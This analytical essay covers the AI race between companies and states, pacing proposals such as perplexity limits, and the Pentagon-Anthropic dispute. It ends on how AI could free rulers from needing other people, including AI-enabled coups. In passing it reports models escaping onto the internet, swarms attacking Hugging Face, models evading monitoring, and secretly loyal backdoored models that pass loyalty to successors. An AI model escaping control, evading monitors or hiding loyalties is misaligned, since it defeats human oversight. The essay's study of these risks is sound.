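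Other researchers dispute that states face a prisoner's dilemma. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that enthusiasts for a race to artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most intellectual work, overestimate what the winner would gain. They add that racing makes a state's opponent more likely to race too, so it is not in the state's own interest. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. If they are right, states need trustworthy information about one another more than they need penalties. But governments act on what they believe they stand to gain or lose, so the argument only helps if leaders accept it.

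### Company promises under pressure

Competition can weaken AI companies' commitments to restraint. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause training or delay a release whenever its models became too capable for its safeguards. The April 2025 revision of OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announces the change and judges that it would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm.

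In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors continued. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

Both revisions fit the race model, and OpenAI's clause almost restates it. But competition may not have been the only cause, because a company that found its old rule awkward for other reasons could also point to its rivals. Conditional promises are hard to interpret for a similar reason. In June 2026 Anthropic offered to slow down if every rival did the same. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post on the blog Tech Trenches, calls this a pledge that the company would never have to keep. A company with an assurance problem would make the offer sincerely, but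 a company in a prisoner's dilemma could also make it, without giving anything up, if it expected at least one rival to refuse.

### The slowdown call of September 2026

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety work could catch up. He proposed this because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and because the models that attacked Hugging Face in July had worked together as a swarm. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

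Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. In the supplier game, the evaluators would provide the verification that an agreement needs, but they could not punish a company for breaking it.

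When Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei called for the AI industry to slow down, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, agreed within hours. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the call. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had already signed a petition asking the US government to help pace automated AI development, according to AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026). Joe Benton, who had just left Anthropic's safety staff, wrote that many safety researchers felt their companies were "trapped in a race", according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026).

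President Trump rejected the proposal, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China called it a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto Romero in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to most of the competitors, also disagreed, The Indian Express reported.

Antitrust law was another obstacle. Six days after the essay, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company for agreeing to hold back improvements to their products, according to Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026). Amodei had foreseen this problem and wanted the government to waive antitrust law for such agreements. Two competing shops face much the same choice as the two DNA suppliers: both would profit if prices stayed high, but each gains by undercutting the other. Antitrust law deliberately keeps them in that position because shoppers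 benefit. An agreement to slow AI can be defended only by its effect on people outside the agreement, and a court in an antitrust case is badly placed to weigh a lower chance of catastrophe against slower improvements to a chatbot.

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a White House accord on superintelligence. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that Trump called it "morally binding", which means no court can enforce it. The industry did not visibly slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic had both released cheaper models a week before the accord, on 22 September, and in November METR found no bottleneck likely to stop Anthropic's progress in the following 12 months. METR also judged that the company's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating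 AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Some companies did slow down on their own, however. On 20 September an OpenAI model in training got onto the internet through a fault in the network filters. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models and resumed training 11 days later. Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. It also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, and asked Congress to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days.

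These pauses are evidence against the simplest version of the race, in which no company would give up even a day. But they were short, and OpenAI said the competitive disadvantage from its own pause was a reason for common standards. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin, so only the company can say whether it paused. The blog concedes that Anthropic told investors about the delay in its October share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. An unverifiable pause may still reduce danger, but it can't reassure rivals enough to solve an assurance problem.

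### Agreeing on a limit

A common limit requires a measure that rivals can apply to one another. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity on 22 November in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations. Researchers usually report its logarithm, called the loss. They measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

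On OpenAI's test data, taken from its own software, the loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 for a recent model that began producing major mathematical results. Pachocki expects new abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68 but cannot say what they will be. He proposed that developers agree not to pass a certain level until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

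Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one, so negotiators would have little time to choose a number.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, adopted the idea on 30 November. They called for limits on how far AI may surpass people and said these limits could rise as safeguards improve. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, they argued that common standards would keep careful developers from losing ground. Infobae notes that they specified no figure, deadline or referee, and gave government no role. Without a referee, each company would still decide for itself whether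 it had kept the agreement, as in the supplier game without inspectors.

On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to work on shared measures, but found three faults in using loss as the measure. One is that it ignores reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, OpenAI's o3 had a loss of 0.902 and scored 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, while GPT-4.5 had a lower loss of 0.876 but scored only 137. A limit set between those two losses would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

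A perplexity limit is also easy to cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover note that a developer could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026). The model would predict ordinary text badly, so it would appear weaker than it was. They still think a perplexity limit would be better than none, as one part of a larger scheme.

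Kaplan's third objection is that companies under such a limit would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against their makers' intentions. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. A badly chosen limit could therefore increase the risk it was meant to reduce. Kaplan would also track what finished models can do, how well they evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

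Limiting computing power instead would also have a problem. Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and California's SB 53 counts a model as frontier only above that level.

Publishing these figures could make companies less careful. In a 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams that know one another's capabilities take fewer precautions than teams that know nothing. But companies can't agree on a limit without revealing roughly where they stand. Pachocki acknowledged that the data would help OpenAI's competitors. The disclosure will have been worthwhile if the companies reach an agreement that outsiders can verify, but if the talks fail, it will only have given each company a better idea of how close its rivals are.

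### Races between states

A regulator could make two DNA suppliers screen their orders by penalizing them if they didn't, but no regulator has that power over the United States and China. Each government also hears from advisers who think falling behind would be worse than most accidents.

In April 2025, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which the US Congress created, published *Charting the Future of Biotechnology*. The commission argued that China had treated biotechnology as a strategic priority for 20 years and that the United States had about three years to respond or might never catch up. It expected a sudden breakthrough, comparable to the arrival of ChatGPT, that would favour whichever country achieved it first. It wanted at least $15 billion of new federal spending over five years, and simpler routes to market for products that regulators already understand.

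The commission's case depends on biotechnology being a race that someone can win outright, and there is little evidence that it is. Several companies can sell competing medicines, patents disclose how an invention works, and clinical trials take years whoever designed the molecule. A country can lose factories and suppliers that are hard to rebuild, but that is more a reason to invest in them than to take risks with pathogens. The commission did not ask for such risks, and it recommended support for safe and secure research.

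Talk of a race does not weaken every safeguard. The White House called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, but the plan also required federally funded institutions to buy DNA from suppliers that screen orders. NSTM-6 later set out this requirement in detail. Screening puts American researchers at little disadvantage to their Chinese rivals, whereas a pause in training frontier models could make the United States lose its lead. Trump rejected such a pause.

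Amodei accepts part of this reasoning. He wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them, and that they should make their lead as large as possible. Qian found in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that nobody in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough. In the race model, a leader can take full precautions when its lead exceeds its enmity, but the people Qian spoke to behave as if no lead would ever be large enough. Qian also argues that alarm about China often confuses resources with results. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States but lacks the advanced chips to turn it into computing power.

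ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* tries to estimate how much of the American lead would be lost through restraint. It puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind, and 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies held each new model back for six months, their Chinese rivals would also have to wait six months to learn from it, so the gap might barely change. Limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. These estimates are rough, and delaying releases would not restrict companies' internal use of models, which Amodei thinks is the source of the acceleration.

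The number of competitors also matters. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries aiming at general AI, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns, and warns that the least cautious developer may decide the outcome. Few of those projects could have afforded a frontier model in 2026, but the warning still points to a limitation of Armstrong and colleagues' race model, which assumes that every team is equally careful by nature. In that model, one team's withdrawal lowers the risk when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. If the most careful team withdraws, however, the risk can rise. Companies that say they would rather stop but keep building usually defend themselves with this argument.

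### Competing on safety, and profiting from the race

Rivals can also push one another towards more caution. Amodei calls this a race to the top, and in a second essay in November he described how it works in hiring. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices persuaded them to join, and those companies often become interested in the practice. The embedded evaluators are a better example, because outsiders could see it happen. On 12 September Anthropic promised to admit them, and OpenAI soon said it would do the same.

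In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence by racing there itself, and that it could set the same good example from second place. He also doubts that the best practices on offer are good enough. Companies will copy a practice if it is visible and cheap, since it helps them attract customers and recruits. Leaving a model untrained for six months is expensive and hard for outsiders to see, and no developer has done so to match a rival.

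Some races start because people who would profit from them claim they are already under way. During the 1960 US presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By late 1961 American intelligence had established that the United States was ahead, but the warning had already helped to justify building more missiles. Chipmakers, AI companies and military contractors could all gain if a government believes it is losing a race.

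Companies can profit from a truce too. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. OpenAI also had reasons to welcome a slower race. Infobae reports that OpenAI's revenue had stalled at about $50 billion a year, while four of its computing contracts committed it to pay about $710 billion over several years.

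The two companies' proposals would not help them equally, though. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days for every frontier developer would largely keep developers in their current order, with Anthropic in front. A fixed limit on capability would stop the leader first and let the others catch up. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI backed OpenAI's initiative and reported a loss of 0.819 for his company's base model on the same test data, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開*. If developers had to stop at a loss of 0.76, Microsoft could keep improving its model while OpenAI waited, whereas a limit of 0.68 would let OpenAI continue as well.

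## How new technology is absorbed by those who already hold power

A limit on AI capability that let Microsoft catch up with OpenAI would help one of the world's richest companies compete with a firm founded in 2015. But Microsoft also took a stake of about 27 per cent in OpenAI when it restructured in October 2025, so Microsoft stands to gain whichever company builds the better model. Cases like this support the second step of the joint argument, that until a technology is regulated, those already competing for power decide how it is used.

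### Telling absorption from its lookalikes

Existing leaders absorb a technology only if they control it, meaning they can decide who else gets it and on what terms. Three other outcomes are easy to confuse with absorption.

| Outcome | What happens | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption | Old leaders control the technology and keep their lead | The same names top the ranking before and after, and they can cut others off |
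| Adoption | Old leaders use the technology, and so does everyone else | Rivals can buy it on the same terms, and nobody's rank changes |
| Replacement | Newcomers take the leading positions | New names top the ranking, and the old leaders can't cut them off |
| Diffusion | Everyone's hold weakens | The leaders' combined share falls, and outsiders need nobody's permission |

Whether a new technology leaves the same people in power depends on which kind of power is being ranked. A technology can bring new companies to the top of an industry while the same few armies remain the strongest. Knowing who can cut others off from resources they need is usually more informative than knowing who is at the top, because a newcomer that rents all its machines from an older company has displaced less than its wealth suggests. An old leader may also stay on top for reasons unrelated to the technology, so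 anyone who claims that it absorbed the technology must also show that the technology helped it stay there.

### The tomato harvester

The political theorist Langdon Winner argued in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) that people can settle a dispute through the design of a machine. In the mid-1880s Cyrus McCormick II spent an estimated $500,000 on moulding machines for his Chicago reaper factory to get rid of the workers' union. The machines made worse castings at a higher cost than his skilled workers had, and he abandoned them after three years, by which time the union was gone.

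Powerful groups usually absorb new technology without such a scheme. In the 1940s, researchers at the University of California began to develop both a machine that cuts down whole tomato plants and shakes off the fruit, and a tougher, less tasty tomato that could survive the shaking. Growers had little use for the machine while a government programme supplied them with low-paid Mexican workers. That programme ended in December 1964, and within about five years machines were harvesting nearly all of California's canning tomatoes.

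The machine saved $5 to $7 a ton but cost more than $50,000, so it suited only large farms. According to Winner, the number of growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while output rose. By the late 1970s, an estimated 32,000 jobs had disappeared. Farmworkers' lawyers sued the university for spending public money to benefit a few private interests. The university replied that accepting their argument would rule out any research with a practical use. The farmworkers won a partial victory at trial in 1987 but lost on appeal in 1989, about 25 years after growers started buying the machines.

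Large growers absorbed the technology, although two scholars who studied the case concluded that the inventors had not wanted to concentrate the industry. The university worked on the problems that large growers had, and only those growers could afford the solution.

Winner also considered a stronger claim, that some technologies require a particular political order. The atom bomb needs a strict chain of command under any government, whereas solar power is merely well suited to local control. Frontier AI is closer to solar power, since it favours central control but does not require it. Training a model costs so much that large organisations have an advantage, but a finished model does not need a single owner, since anyone with the weights can copy it. Who controls AI therefore depends partly on choices such as whether to publish the weights. Winner thought people have most freedom to make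 such choices when a technology is new, before investment and habit fix them, which is close to Collingridge's dilemma applied to power.

### Who gains from a new machine

In 1970 the economists Andrew Schmitz and David Seckler calculated that the tomato harvester saved enough money to pay the displaced pickers their lost wages and still leave a large gain. The pickers received no such compensation and lacked the power to demand it.

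Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a general theory of such cases in *Power and Progress* (2023). They argue that wages don't necessarily rise when machines raise output per worker, although many people assume they do. An employer decides whether to hire based on what one more worker would add. Suppose ten people in a warehouse move 1,000 boxes a day, and an eleventh would move 100 more. After the owner installs robots, two people move 2,000 boxes a day, but a third would add almost nothing. Output per worker has risen tenfold, but the owner has less reason than before to hire anyone or raise pay.

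In their account, workers share the gains when new machines create new tasks for people and when workers have bargaining power. They argue that British workers got little from the early decades of the Industrial Revolution, and that this changed in the later nineteenth century with new industries, unions and wider voting rights. Historians still dispute when wages began to rise. The theory is mainly about income, and a technology can make its owners much richer without giving them more control over anyone. But it explains how powerful people can absorb a new technology without conspiring, since those who pay for research choose which machines get built and tend to choose ones that solve their own problems.

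In *The Master Switch* (2010), Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia University, describes a cycle in which information industries start open, come under the control of one company or a cartel, and eventually open again. The Bell telephone company started in 1877 as a small rival to Western Union, the telegraph giant, and drove it out of the telephone business within two years by suing over patents. When Bell's main patents expired in 1893 and 1894, thousands of independent telephone companies formed. Bell, by then called AT&T, bought many of them and refused to connect others to its long-distance lines. In 1913 it escaped an antitrust case by promising the US government that it would limit its purchases and connect the independents. It dominated American telephones until the government broke it up in 1984.

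Wu chose industries that had closed, so his cycle is a pattern to look for, not a law. The telephone case still shows why a newcomer's rise can be misread when it is judged from a single date. In 1880 Bell was replacing Western Union, but by 1910 it was absorbing the independents, as Western Union had failed to do to Bell.

### Chips, data centres and capital

AI developers depend on a few suppliers. One Dutch company, ASML, sells the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of those chips, and Nvidia designs most of the ones used for AI. Young AI companies have mostly got these chips through deals with older companies.

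In January 2025 the staff of the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition regulator, published a study of the investments that Microsoft, Amazon and Google had made in OpenAI and Anthropic. The deals committed the AI developers to spend much of the money on the investor's computing services, so part of it came back to the investor as sales. The investors also got a share of future revenue or profits and some rights to be consulted. The staff warned that such deals could make it harder for developers to change suppliers and for others to get computing power, but did not find that anyone had broken the law.

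Governments need these suppliers too. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, called computing power one of the department's biggest challenges (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon cannot train a model on classified data in a commercial data centre, so it has asked Congress to pay for data centres that the government would own and contractors would run. Companies therefore mostly control computing power, and the world's best-funded military is trying to buy some of that control.

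### Lobbying and access

In August 2025, technology investors and executives, including the firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a campaign group with more than $100 million in funding. It backs candidates who prefer a light national standard to separate state laws. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports stricter rules.

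The elections of November 2026 suggest that money does not reliably buy AI policy. The newsletter Transformer judged that the AI industry's groups did poorly, that pro-safety groups did well, and that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. It also found that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, so the results are better evidence of the limits of campaign spending than of what voters want. The defeat was not industry-wide, since Anthropic had funded the pro-safety side.

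Companies can also influence policy out of public view. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set up Project Meridian to recommend which technologies and weapons the military will need. IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026) reports that the project's leaders are Elon Musk, Palmer Luckey (founder of the weapons maker Anduril) and former House Speaker Newt Gingrich. Musk's and Luckey's companies both sell to the Pentagon. Three watchdog groups sued, alleging that the project breaks a law requiring federal advisory committees to hold open meetings and have balanced membership.

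On 23 November a federal judge ordered the Pentagon to preserve the project's records. The Pentagon had already promised to keep them, but the judge regarded this as asking for trust without verification, according to Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities ‘Have Been Entirely Opaque,’ Judge Says*. MITRE, the nonprofit that runs the project, says that taking part does not help a company win contracts.

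This is good evidence of access but not yet of regulatory capture. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter standard for capture in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Anyone alleging it must show what policy would have served the public, that the actual policy served the industry instead, and that the industry caused the difference. Nobody can apply that standard to Project Meridian until it makes its recommendations and the Pentagon acts on them.

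### Maven

The Maven Smart System, which the American military uses to find and choose targets, is a clear example of a state using AI to extend its existing power. It grew out of a 2017 project to label objects in drone footage. Google was the first technology partner but withdrew in 2018 after its staff protested, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026). The data company Palantir replaced it, so the military still got the technology. Palantir's software now combines data from more than 150 sources, such as satellite images, radar and intercepted signals, to mark possible targets and suggest a weapon for each.

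The ceiling on Palantir's contract rose from $480 million in 2024 to $1.3 billion in May 2025. Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the Pentagon's second-in-command ordered Maven to become a "program of record", with a lasting place in the budget, by the end of September. Palantir says people still select and approve the targets. Harper reports that the number of users rose from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September.

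The war on Iran, which began on 28 February, accounts for much of that growth. Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in 38 days. Yet *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) describes how, nearly nine months later, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that risked passing through the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, told O'Connor that leaders had mistaken speed and scale for victory. The Pentagon clearly controls this technology and can destroy more with it, but it is much less clear whether it can get more of what it wants from an enemy.

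The Pentagon also controls most of the evidence about how well the system works. An American missile killed well over a hundred people at a school in the Iranian town of Minab, and many critics blamed AI. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials who said the target probably came from a list compiled by people, who had missed signs that part of a military compound had become a school. The officials may be right, but by late November the Pentagon had not released its own findings.

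### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Maven used Anthropic's Claude, which became awkward when Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its remaining restrictions and allow all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

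On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would either designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems, or use a wartime production law to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was indispensable. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. In early March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws.

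The Pentagon argued that it could not rely on a supplier that might disable or alter its model during an operation. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic had wanted a role in approving operations and had become increasingly hostile through the press. Hegseth accused the company of seeking a veto over the military. Anthropic replied that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI can do with Americans' data. It accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help with the move to another supplier.

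Each account has some support. According to Michael, Anthropic had proposed that the Pentagon call it in real time to request an exception to a restriction, which resembles an approval role. But Anthropic showed that it could not see, change or shut down a model after delivering it, and the government produced no evidence to the contrary. On 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, a message that officials who feared sabotage would be unlikely to send.

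On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation and both wider bans, ruling that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism. But on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the label depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

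*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) reports that the majority found the designation justified because Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply altered updates. Every AI developer trains and updates its models, so what set Anthropic apart was its restrictions and the dispute over them. *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because, in her view, the law does not treat a contractor's honest and open enforcement of restrictions as a supply chain risk.

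On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department, but other agencies may use it. Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business because of the designation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*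 (2026).

The Pentagon barred its contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic, using the state's power as a customer to punish the company for the terms it set. Simply buying from another supplier would have been ordinary procurement. Anthropic did not give way. But Hegseth had ordered in January that every Pentagon AI contract must allow any lawful use, and OpenAI announced its own deal hours after the break with Anthropic. The Pentagon can therefore get its terms from the rest of the industry even if it loses in court.

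Hegseth's best argument is that elected leaders, not technology executives, should decide how the country fights. A company that could veto military decisions would hold power without accountability. But a promise to act lawfully restrains the Pentagon only as much as the law does, and Anthropic's complaint about surveillance was that the law had not kept up with AI. Congress could settle both questions by passing laws.

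### Newcomers and open models

Anthropic's rise is the best evidence against absorption. Investors valued the company, founded in 2021, at $965 billion by mid-2026. Nvidia was worth about $320 billion at the start of 2021 and passed $5 trillion in October 2025. On a list of the most valuable companies, new leaders appear to be replacing old ones.

Anthropic has so far joined the powerful without displacing many of them, and some of them can still restrict its business. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have all invested in Anthropic, and all supply it with chips or data centres. Anthropic has spread its work across several of them, so no single one could easily shut it down, but together they share in its profits and control what it needs to grow. The US government has more direct power. It took away much of Anthropic's government business in March, and its export directive in June led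 the company to switch off its two best models within hours.

The best open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by months, which is evidence that AI abilities spread. How much this weakens the leaders depends on how fast AI improves. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, a developer six months ahead has models that can handle tasks about three times as long. Anyone can eventually get a given ability, but the leaders keep their advantage as long as they keep improving their models. A downloaded model also needs chips to run on, and a hobbyist can run one copy while the owner of a data centre can run many thousands.

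The evidence supports only a weaker version of the claim that whoever held power before AI will control it afterwards. Newcomers can become very rich and influential, but they have relied on chips, capital and legal permission from older companies and governments, which have kept a share of the gains and some ability to cut the newcomers off. The evidence is strongest for the American state and weakest for the idea that campaign money buys AI law. Even the weaker version would fail if open models caught up and chips became cheap enough for anyone to run those models at scale, or if a company like Anthropic owned enough of its own supply to refuse both its investors and the government.

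## How AI could reduce rulers' dependence on other people

Amazon, Nvidia and the US government can each restrict what Anthropic does because Anthropic needs something from each of them. Powerful people depend on others in the same way, since a president needs soldiers who follow orders and a factory owner needs workers who turn up. The fourth step of the joint argument is that AI can make its holders' advantage last. One of the main reasons to believe it is that AI could end much of this dependence. The reasoning runs:

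1. Rulers and owners can't do everything themselves, so they need soldiers, officials, workers and taxpayers.
2. Those people can refuse to cooperate, or threaten to.
3. To keep them cooperating, rulers and owners share wealth and power with them, through wages, public services and political rights.
4. AI, together with robots, could do the same work without refusing.
5. Rulers and owners would then have less reason to share.

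Subordinates who refuse orders can stop a ruler in a single night. On 3 December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The head of the army's special forces later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag the legislators out and that he had not complied. Within three hours of the declaration, the legislators voted to end martial law, and Yoon lost office the following April. But one person's refusal is rarely enough. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The army imprisoned him, and other officers carried out the order.

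Workers and taxpayers usually bargain more slowly, by striking, emigrating or hiding their income. Over decades, governments and employers learn what they must offer.

### What a ruler has to give away

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three other political scientists developed a general theory of this bargaining in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). They call everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader the selectorate, and the people whose support the leader actually needs the winning coalition. In a democracy the coalition may include about half the voters, while a military dictator may need only a few hundred officers. A leader can reward the coalition with public goods that benefit everyone, such as clean water, or with private rewards that go only to its members, such as cash and jobs.

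Suppose the ruler of a country of 10 million people has to give each coalition member benefits worth $500 a year. A health service that costs $1 billion a year would be worth $500 to each person in the country.

| Size of the coalition | Cost of paying each member $500 | What the ruler does | What everyone else gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | $2 billion | Funds the health service for $1 billion | The same health service |
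| 400,000 | $200 million | Pays cash | Nothing |
| 4,000 | $2 million | Pays cash | Nothing |

Once the coalition falls below two million, giving its members cash is cheaper than funding the health service. The ruler then closes the service because most of the people it helps can't threaten the ruler, even though it is worth five times what it costs.

The price of loyalty can also change. In the theory, members who switch to a challenger risk being left out of the new coalition, so they stay loyal for little if the ruler could easily replace them. But if the 4,000 are engineers and only they can run the army's AI, they can ask for much more. At $250,000 each, the ruler would again be spending $1 billion, and none of that money would pay for anyone else's health care.

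The evidence for the theory is weaker than its logic. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues found that leaders with large coalitions provide more public goods, but Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone (2008) reported in "Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival" that most of the findings they re-examined no longer held once they properly controlled for democracy. Large coalitions and democracy usually occur together, so it is hard to tell whether rulers share because they need many supporters or because courts, parties and a free press make them share.

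### Oil money

Governments that live on oil, which political scientists call rentier states, can pay their bills without taxing many people. They offer a partial preview of how AI could make rulers less dependent on other people. The resource curse is the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with more varied economies. Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that this is partly because a ruler with an oil field has little to gain from educating people to become taxpayers.

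A comparison by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog suggests that resource wealth doesn't always lead autocrats to neglect their people. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 a head from natural resources, and an autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths were still 109 per thousand in 2010, and the president's small circle kept the oil money.

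Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threats that the rulers faced. Oman's sultan came to power during an armed rebellion, so he had good reason to buy popular support. Neither ruler needed taxpayers, but the sultan still had to fear the population. Oil frees a ruler only from dependence on taxpayers, whereas AI could also replace the police who watch for revolts and the soldiers who put them down.

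Scholars dispute how general the resource curse is. In "Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?" (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found that greater reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. Some poor autocracies may rely on oil because they never developed other industries.

### AI-enabled coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research nonprofit Forethought, argues that a head of state, a company executive or a military official could use advanced AI to seize control of a country without needing many accomplices. The paper identifies three risk factors.

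Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to them personally. Generals who order an illegal attack today have to persuade other officers, which they would not need to do with an army of obedient drones.

The head of an AI company, or an employee with the right access, could also build a model that seems to serve its users but is secretly loyal to one person. If armies and ministries bought the model, that person could take control of them all at once. A model that helps build its successors could pass this loyalty on to them.

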